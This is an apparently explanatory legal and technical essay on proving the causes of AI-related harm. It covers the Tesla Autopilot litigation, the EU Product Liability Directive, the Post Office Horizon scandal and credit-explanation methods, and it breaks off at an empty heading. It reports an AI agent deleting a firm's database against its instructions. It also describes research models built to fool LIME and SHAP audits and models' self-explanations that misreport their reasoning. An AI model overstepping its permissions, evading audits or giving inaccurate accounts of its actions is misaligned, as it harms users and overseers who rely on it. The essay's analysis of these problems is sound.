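Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have them. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker who knew Tesla's computers well, and the hacker recovered data from the car's Autopilot unit. Tesla turned out to have had a copy all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

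The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected the obstacles ahead but had not warned McGee. But they did not have to explain the software's neural networks. They claimed that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

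In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and awarded about $43 million in compensation for Tesla's share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Juries give no reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. But without the data, the plaintiffs would have had much weaker evidence of what the software detected, and jurors would not have heard that Tesla had overlooked its own copy.

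Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending and has joined other business groups in asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn it or at least cut the punitive damages. Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek (2026). If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

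Few claimants could pay for this kind of search. They also have few alternatives to a company's own data, partly because US federal law bars them from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages claim.

### Inferring carelessness, or not asking about it

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell on a man walking past a dealer's premises in Liverpool. He could not say why it had fallen, but the English court held that he did not have to, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. The dealer therefore had to answer the claim.

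Courts generally draw this inference only if the accident is the kind that seldom happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In many American states, jurors may then find negligence, but the defendant does not have to disprove it. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeal court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose passenger was hurt when the bike tipped over. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist proved otherwise.

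Florida courts also let jurors infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, August 2026) reports that a Florida appeal court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

Such inferences are harder to draw about AI agents. Jurors know that barrels should stay in warehouses, but they have little experience with the mistakes that even a carefully built agent would make. Several companies also usually control different parts of the system.

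Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether anyone was careless. In Germany, the keeper of a car must pay for injuries that its operation causes, up to a statutory limit, unless an event such as a natural disaster caused them. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car there can recover damages from the keeper, in practice the keeper's insurer, without finding out what the software did.

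Product liability is strict in a weaker sense, because the injured person still has to prove a defect. In design cases, American courts often ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which raises many of the same questions as a claim of carelessness.

Strict liability may help a pedestrian who mainly needs money more than any explanation would. If the payments are large enough, it also gives whoever pays a reason to find the cause, but the payer can keep the findings private. An insurer may also find it cheaper to settle ten similar claims than to investigate one, which would leave future pedestrians at the same risk.

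### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability with new rules on evidence. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

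The Directive counts software as a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems and says software can qualify even if it runs in the cloud. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the Directive, only human beings can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The applicant in Case A could not use the Directive, because a refused loan is none of these.

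A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including a product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The claimant can sue the manufacturer or the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or representative in the EU. Each liable company may have to pay for the whole loss, though it can then recover what it can from the others, so the claimant does not have to divide the blame among them. No contract can exclude this liability to the injured person.

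Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets while still using them in the case, much as they can under the GDPR.

Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable way. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies that they may have to compile or classify evidence for this purpose, and cannot always hand over documents as they are. This could be the most useful part of Article 9 for a claimant facing a million lines of log files. But the article covers only evidence the defendant has, and it does not require anyone to keep logs.

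### When an EU court will presume a defect

A presumption is a fact that a court treats as proved unless the other side disproves it. Article 10 of the Directive keeps the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it adds five presumptions:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
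| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

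Suppose a robot lawnmower that steers with a neural network leaves its owner's garden and injures a neighbour. If the neighbour can show that the mower crossed a correctly marked boundary, a court might well call that an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The injury is typical of a mower that fails to stay within its boundary, so the court would also presume that the defect caused it.

The manufacturer can rebut either presumption without explaining the neural network. For example, its logs might show that somebody carried the mower over the fence and switched it on. If the manufacturer can only say that it doesn't know what happened, the presumption stands.

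The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove matters most when the malfunction is less obvious. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. Under the preamble, a court can find the difficulty excessive without requiring the claimant to explain the AI system's particular characteristics or how they make proof harder.

Claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the Directive does not define. In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so likelihood is a much easier test. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so the presumption will add very little unless courts read "likely" as a lower standard.

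A manufacturer that cannot rebut the presumptions may still have a defence under Article 11. It can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect lies in software still under its control, including updates. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer may struggle to use this second defence for a fault buried in a neural network, because testing can often reveal a fault that nobody can explain.

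EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and some will probably be late. When Reed Smith reviewed their progress less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts and seven were at an earlier stage, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its bill in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

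A claimant generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, claimants will mostly depend on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

National laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants. Reed Smith doubts that this is allowed, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. However, countries may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

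### The Post Office and its computer

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which can work against a person who doesn't have that evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical.

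In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, soon found that Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain. Prosecutors, often the Post Office itself, obtained more than 900 convictions for offences such as theft and false accounting.

The Post Office also sued for the money. In 2007 it won about £26,000 from Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington and represented himself in court. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, which he could not do without technical evidence about Horizon. The court also ordered him to pay about £321,000 in legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

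In principle, a sub-postmaster needed only some evidence of a fault to overcome the presumption that the computer was working properly. But most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's internal records, and a sub-postmaster who could not already point to a fault had trouble persuading anyone to produce them.

The outcome changed when 555 claimants pooled their resources to sue the Post Office. Their expert studied thousands of Fujitsu's records of errors and repairs. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

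Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it in criminal cases. It suggested that routine material such as text messages and digital photographs should be exempt from any stricter test. The presumption was still law at the end of 2025. A narrower presumption would let prosecutors use ordinary phone records without an expert, but would make them prove that a system like Horizon was reliable.

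### Machine output and expert witnesses in American courts

In American federal courts, a party introducing a computer's output need only give some evidence that the process produces accurate results. Expert testimony faces a stricter test under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An engineer who wants to tell jurors why a car's software did not brake has to satisfy the judge on these points and then answer the other side's questions. An expert who used an AI tool to reach a conclusion must meet the same test.

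It is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, describes the problem in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A witness who merely "pressed the button" might present a facial recognition match with no idea how the system works.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would have applied the Rule 702 test to such output. Critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this".

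In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under its commentary, if nobody can explain the system, a judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing evidence such as validation studies with a low error rate.

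This is a sensible approach to a face-matching program. Jurors want to know whether two photographs show the same person, and the result from a program with a good record on thousands of similar pairs is useful evidence even if nobody can follow its calculations. But a low error rate does not explain a particular failure. A study might show that a car's software misses one stop sign in 100,000, but jurors can learn almost nothing from that about whether it missed the one at the crash site.

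The agent in the PocketOS incident also wrote that it had violated its instructions. A claimant might want to use such a statement to explain the deletion. Furman's committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which excludes many out-of-court statements, probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine a program. The claimant would still need to show that a model's account of its own behaviour is reliable evidence of what caused it, and an expert would need more than the account itself to establish that.

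Rule 707 will not take effect soon. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above Furman's sent it back for more work in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project of AI evidence rules.

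### Suing over the deleted records

In Case B, the firm could sue the agent's maker for negligence without knowing why the model wrote the delete command. It would argue that a careful maker would have built the agent to ask a person before deleting a database. The transcript and the host's logs could show that the agent did not ask, and an employee could testify that they would have refused. Together, these points could establish that the maker was careless and that its carelessness caused the deletion.

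The maker would reply that the firm had given the agent access to a powerful password and had kept its backups where the same command could delete them. A court might divide the loss between them. The firm could not easily ask the court to infer from the deletion alone that the maker was careless, because the firm controlled part of what went wrong. The claim might also fail for reasons unrelated to explanation, since the maker's terms of service may limit its liability, and courts in England and many American states are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

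The firm's most urgent task is to ask the agent's maker, the model's provider and the host to preserve their records. Once they have notice of a likely claim, they will find it much harder to defend a later deletion as routine.

The firm could not claim under the Directive, because a company cannot claim for its own losses and the firm used the records professionally. Its customers' claims would probably fail too if they lost only the information in those records. But if the firm were a clinic and a patient had an allergic reaction because their notes had vanished, the patient could claim for the injury, provided they could show that a defect in the agent caused it.

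If a private individual tells a new agent to tidy a folder of family photographs and it deletes them all, a court could treat this as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The maker could rebut that presumption with a transcript showing that the user asked for an empty folder and confirmed the deletion. Even if the user won, the photographs might be worth very little money, and compensation for distress would depend on national law.

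### Whether presumptions punish honest uncertainty

Developers can object that these presumptions make them liable for ignorance that is nobody's fault. A developer might disclose every log and test result and still be unable to say why its model acted as it did. If a court then finds that a defect is likely and that proof is excessively difficult, the developer has to disprove the defect, perhaps while understanding the model no better than the claimant does. Some developers would pay for harm that their products did not cause, and others might decide not to sell useful products.

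Somebody must bear an unexplained loss. Under the ordinary rule, it is the injured person, who may be just as honest as the developer and usually knows less about the product. The developer chose to sell a product it could not fully explain. It can test the product further, keep better records, buy insurance and include the cost in the price. The presumption does not accuse the developer of anything, since strict liability does not depend on blame. Under Article 10, a court cannot presume a defect from uncertainty alone.

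This reply is convincing when the developer withheld evidence or the product plainly malfunctioned. It is less convincing when the defendant is a small company that built its product on a large provider's model. An injured person could sue that company and rely on the presumptions, and the company might have no access to the evidence that would rebut them. If it then tried to recover the money from the provider, national law would govern that claim, and the company might have to prove the defect in the model without the presumptions.

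The presumptions could still improve the evidence in later cases by giving companies a reason to keep logs. A company that keeps no logs has nothing to disclose under Article 9, which hurts the claimant. But once the claimant has shown an obvious malfunction, the missing logs hurt the company instead, because it has little evidence to rebut the presumption.

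## What explanation methods show about a scoring model

A lender that refuses an applicant because of a neural network's score can't find its reasons by inspecting the network's weights. It usually runs a second program that feeds altered versions of the applicant's data into the network and derives an explanation from the resulting scores. What this program computes therefore largely determines whether the refusal letter is as accurate as the law requires.

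### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This is easy for a points model but harder for a neural network, where the effect of one input can depend on the others.

Suppose the lender in Case A replaces its points model with a neural network that uses only income and arrears. The applicant earns €24,000 and has one entry for arrears, the unpaid phone bill. To explain the score of 20, the lender picks a reference applicant who earns €40,000 and has no arrears, and also scores the two imaginary people in between:

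| Income | Arrears | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's | None | 50 |
| Applicant's | None | 40 |
| Reference's | Applicant's | 45 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20 |

The applicant scores 30 points less than the reference. The lower income alone reduces the score by 10 points, and the arrears alone reduce it by 5. The other 15 points are lost only when someone has both, so the lender needs a rule for dividing those 15 points between the two factors.

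The usual rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The program changes the facts one at a time from the reference's to the applicant's, records how far the score moves at each step, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order. If income changes first, the score falls from 50 to 40, and changing the arrears then lowers it to 20. If the arrears change first, the score falls from 50 to 45, and changing income then lowers it to 20. Income's share is the average of −10 and −25, which is −17.5, and the arrears' share is the average of −20 and −5, which is −12.5. The two shares add up to the whole gap of −30.

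For *n* factors, the share of factor *j* is:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of factors, and *v*(*S*) is the score of a profile with the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The bracket is the change in the score when factor *j* switches after the factors in *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *j*. With two factors, it is always one half.

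SHAP, the best-known software for this, normally averages over many reference people instead of using one. The main alternative, LIME, generates many hypothetical people who resemble the applicant, scores them all with the model, and fits a straight-line rule to the results. The rule's slope for income measures how much income matters to the scores of people like this applicant.

### The reference applicant

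Now suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns €22,000 and has no arrears. This person scores 38, and would score 18 with the applicant's arrears. The applicant's slightly higher income adds 2 points and the arrears take off 20, whichever fact changes first, so the shares are +2 and −20. The network and the applicant are the same as before, but the main reason for the refusal has changed from income to arrears, and income now counts in the applicant's favour.

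Both calculations are correct, but one explains why the applicant did worse than a comfortable borrower, and the other why they did worse than someone who only just passed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a refusal notice should use a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender did not approve the loan. They examine a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices. The method allows a reference close to the pass mark, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

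The effect is large in more realistic models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated five sets of credit records and explained 400 refusals from each. They compared every refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for being most similar to the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of applicants. Because the data were simulated, they also knew the true formula for the risk of default. Explaining that formula instead of the fitted model changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent, so the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more often than the model's errors did.

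One of their applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. Compared with the random group, the late payments accounted for more than the whole gap in risk, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Compared with the similar group, card use became the main reason, because everyone in that group had also paid late but used only 27 per cent of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant as a pronounced example, but a lender could have sent either explanation, and the applicant could not have known there was another.

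### The smallest change that would have worked

A counterfactual explanation, which the CJEU suggested might be enough for credit scores, avoids sharing anything out. The program looks for the altered profile *x′* that is closest to the applicant's real profile *x* and still passes:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 35$$

The function *f* is the model, and *d* measures how different two profiles are.

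Case A has at least two answers. Without the arrears, the applicant would have scored 40. With the arrears and an income of €40,000, they would have scored 45, and if the score rises steadily with income between €24,000 and €40,000, an income of €33,600 would have been just enough. To decide which change is smaller, the lender has to compare removing the phone bill arrears with adding €9,600 of income. Programs often do this by dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between applicants. If removing an arrears entry counts as 1 and incomes typically vary by €12,000, the rise in income counts as 0.8 and is the smaller change. If incomes typically vary by €8,000, the rise counts as 1.2, and the program will report the arrears instead.

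Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a lender can choose whichever true statement about what would have changed the decision is most convenient, which philosophers have called "explanation hacking". For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that another year of experience would have got them an interview. It could also be true that they would have got one if they had been white. The employer has an obvious motive to send the statement about experience, and an extra year might also be the smallest change by the program's measure.

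A counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still be bad advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account and tells her she needs $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, with $14,000. But the bank's statement applied only to a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000, and a complicated model may reject a 34-year-old with that balance, or even someone with $15,000.

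### Wrong entries and bad reasons

Suppose the phone bill belongs to a stranger with the same name. Every number above stays the same, because both methods take the applicant's data as given. The applicant might notice the mistake if the letter mentions arrears, but with the wealthier reference the main reason is income, and the counterfactual may also be about income. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual exposes the error only if it is about that ratio. They conclude that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show people their records and ask whether anything is wrong.

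Shapley values can even lead people to overlook the entry they most need to check. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns the short history and heavy card use 2 units each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications instead. But if the record of card use is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

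Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. Suppose the model applies a penalty when either of two facts is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fact appears to matter.

The methods also don't show whether the lender was right to count the phone bill at all. The arrears would still take off 20 points if unpaid phone bills had nothing to do with repaying loans. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's example had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length was the second most important factor against them when they were compared with the random group. The researchers had designed the example so that older files carry more risk when card use is high. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would have described the model accurately, but almost any reader would have concluded that their history was too short.

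Checking whether a reason justifies a decision requires comparing it with a rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, did this for California's food benefits. They used a language model to help translate the eligibility rules into formal logic, and reconstructed the agency's explanations and the facts from 50 published appeals. A program then checked each explanation against the rules and identified any provision it conflicted with. It found legal defects in explanations that looked reasonable and complete. A defect shows that the stated reason does not support the decision, though the decision may still be correct on other grounds. A private lender's reasons are harder to check this way because the law mostly lets lenders choose their own criteria.

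### Methods that disagree

If two programs explain the same score differently, the lender has to decide which explanation to rely on. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on eight types of model and four real datasets, and the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the data scientists either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

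More recent results are mixed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that, on a credit risk model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top factor, whether the person owned their home, came eleventh under SHAP. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a computer security study, reports that the two methods agreed on the three most influential factors in 91.4 per cent of 500 cases. The amount of disagreement depends on the model and the data, so a lender would have to measure it on its own system.

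Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that an explanation is right, since two methods can be wrong in the same way. A developer can also increase agreement deliberately, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different methods explain it more consistently.

A regulator can't settle which explanation is faithful by testing them, because the tests also conflict. One common test removes the factors an explanation names and measures how far the score moves. Another keeps only those factors and measures how much of the score survives. In the example about card use, removing heavy card use lowers the risk by 4 units and removing late payments lowers it by 3, so card use ranks higher on the first test. But late payments alone produce 3 units of risk and heavy card use alone produces none, so late payments rank higher on the second.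 Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three published tests, including these two, can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that "faithful" has no complete meaning until somebody specifies what the explanation is claiming, and that the purpose of the notice should determine this. If a law requires an "accurate" reason without stating what the reason is for, the lender makes that choice.

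### Hiding a forbidden factor

Lenders can also build a model to deceive the explanation program, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, demonstrated. LIME and SHAP query the model with invented people, many of whom look unlike anyone real, perhaps because they combine one person's income with another's age. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these invented people. Their system scored real people on a forbidden factor and switched to a harmless one whenever the detector flagged someone as invented.

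They tested this on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with gender as the forbidden factor, and on criminal justice data, with race. The explanation programs mostly sampled the harmless behaviour, so they often reported a harmless factor as the main reason for decisions that depended on gender or race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

The following year, Slack and colleagues did something similar with counterfactuals, training models for which the usual search found equally demanding changes for two groups of people. After a tiny adjustment to the starting data, the search found far easier changes for the favoured group, in some cases 20 times easier. An auditor who compared the ordinary counterfactuals would have concluded that the model treated both groups alike.

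These were demonstrations by researchers, and they don't show that any lender has done this. A lender that wanted to mislead people could do so more easily by choosing the reference. A regulator would have difficulty catching either trick from the explanations alone, and would need access to the model and to real applicants' data.

### Equally good models with different reasons

Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a neural network starts from. A lender that retrained with different numbers would get a different network, often with the same overall accuracy. Suppose a second network also gives the wealthier reference 50 and the applicant 20, but gives the reference 45 when only its income is replaced with the applicant's, and 40 when only its arrears are. The Shapley shares are now −12.5 for income and −17.5 for arrears. Both networks refuse the loan, but the main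 reason depends on which one the lender kept.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) looked for this effect in models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest factors kept similar ranks across models, but the ranks of those in the middle often varied a lot. Refusal notices commonly list several reasons, so the first may be fairly dependable while the third or fourth may depend partly on chance during training.

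Sometimes the models disagree about the decision too. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good networks and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Either those 30 are wrong about this person or the other 70 are, so a network picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a general version of this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. In their proof, a decision is wrong if it differs from the one the lender would make if it knew the true chance of repayment for people with those facts. The result assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own network. They argue that lenders should tell people how divided the models were. This would give an applicant a much better argument than a list of factors, though the lender would have to train the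 extra models.

### What a refused applicant can conclude

That paper is one of several recent German studies of how little the popular methods tell the person affected. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems so absurd that she suspects a mistake. They prove that even if her intuition is right and LIME describes the model well, she can conclude only that the model is inaccurate for somebody with similar data. Counterfactuals and a third method, Anchors, which identifies facts that nearly guarantee the result, can show at most that someone similar would get a wrong decision. Nearly every model makes some such mistakes, so a lender could accept her point and still refuse the loan.

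*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the decision itself. Suppose an applicant receives a score and its SHAP values, and knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, with no limit on its size. The paper shows that the SHAP values then rule out nothing about how the model scores practically any finite list of other people, because some tree would produce the same score and SHAP values for the applicant and give the others any scores that were possible before the explanation. The same holds for a counterfactual unless the lender guarantees that it is the closest one. If the applicant knows that the tree uses only a limited number of questions, both kinds of explanation become informative.

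These proofs allow for extremely erratic models, and a bank's model is probably less erratic. But the applicant can't tell that from the letter. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should add a card describing how far it can be trusted. In their example, from a simple model of German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice holds as long as they don't open a current account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. For SHAP, a card would show whether changing one factor changes the prediction as the SHAP values suggest. Sometimes the card would show that the explanation is useless, which is worth knowing, though the lender is unlikely to welcome it.

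Freiesleben and colleagues also identify evidence that, by a lender's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. Besides disagreement among equally good models, they list wrong data and important facts that the model didn't use. To use wrong data as evidence, the applicant has to see the record and find out what the corrected version would score. In Case A, the applicant could prove that the phone bill belongs to somebody else, enter "no arrears" and get a score of 40, without anyone having to interpret the network.

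Huang and Grote likewise want people to test their own questions on the model. The lender would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers can let someone copy the model or infer private data. Checking for discrimination could quickly reach that limit. An employer's model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Finding this would require testing both changes together, and there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of ten yes-or-no characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest that trained case workers could help people choose what to ask, which would cost far more than an automated letter.

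### Models simple enough to read

Many of these difficulties arise because the lender uses one program to explain another. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop doing this and use models that people can read. She called after-the-fact explanations "misleading and often wrong", a phrase quoted by Günther and colleagues. With a readable model, the calculation shows how the lender reached the score, so the lender doesn't need a separate program whose explanation could be wrong.

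The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues say that complex models such as neural networks often do better. Rudin replies that the difference is usually small when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as credit records do. In a 2018 competition, the credit scoring company FICO released about 10,000 records of home equity credit lines and asked researchers to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones the team had tried.

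Case A illustrates the dispute. The first network deducts 10 points for the lower income, 5 for the arrears, and another 15 because the applicant has both. A plain points model without the extra deduction would give the applicant 50 − 10 − 5 = 35, which is just enough for the loan. If people with both problems default much more often, the points model will approve bad loans. If the network has learned a coincidence in its training data, it is refusing good customers. Only repayment records can settle this, and the answer may differ between lenders.

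The lender could also add a line to the points model that takes off 15 points for having both. The model would stay readable and give the same scores for these four profiles. The lender could state in the refusal letter that income took off 10 points, arrears 5 and the combination 15, without splitting the last figure between income and arrears. A few such lines are manageable, but a model with 300 of them would be readable only in theory. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values can be uninformative even for models that add up a separate contribution from each factor, if those contributions can jump around without limit.

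Even with a readable model, the lender must choose a reference before it can name a principal reason. Any errors in the credit file still affect the result, and the model's rule may be clear but unlawful, as it was in Robodebt. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were sometimes worse at noticing and correcting its errors.

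These are reasons for a lender with a table of facts about each applicant to check a readable model carefully, and they apply at least as strongly to an opaque one. Rudin's option is not available for the agent in Case B, because nobody has built a language model with comparable abilities that a person could read line by line.

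## What can be learned about why a language model acted

An investigator in Case B can't read the agent's model line by line, so they have to use other evidence to work out why it deleted the records. They can ask the model, read the chain of thought it wrote before acting, rerun the episode with something changed, or examine the model's internal computation. Asking takes little effort, but examining the internals takes specialists and access that usually only the provider has.

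### Asking the model afterwards

Asked why the records are gone, the agent will probably give a fluent answer straight away, as the one at PocketOS did. But a language model answers a question about its own conduct as it answers any other, by continuing the text it has been given. Here that text is a transcript ending with the question, and the model writes a plausible continuation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation and found that the model had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training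 text, which did not require those explanations to match the method it had developed for adding as training adjusted its weights.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have inside knowledge of what causes their behaviour, which that example leaves open. The study trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and separately trained each to predict the other's. A model with inside knowledge should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence can, but the other model did just as well. Earlier studies disagree on this question, and the result might differ for larger models.

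Training made models better at predicting their own behaviour, up to roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. Training them to explain themselves in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. An investigator can reasonably check the agent's answer as they would a suggestion from someone who has read the file.

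### Reading the chain of thought

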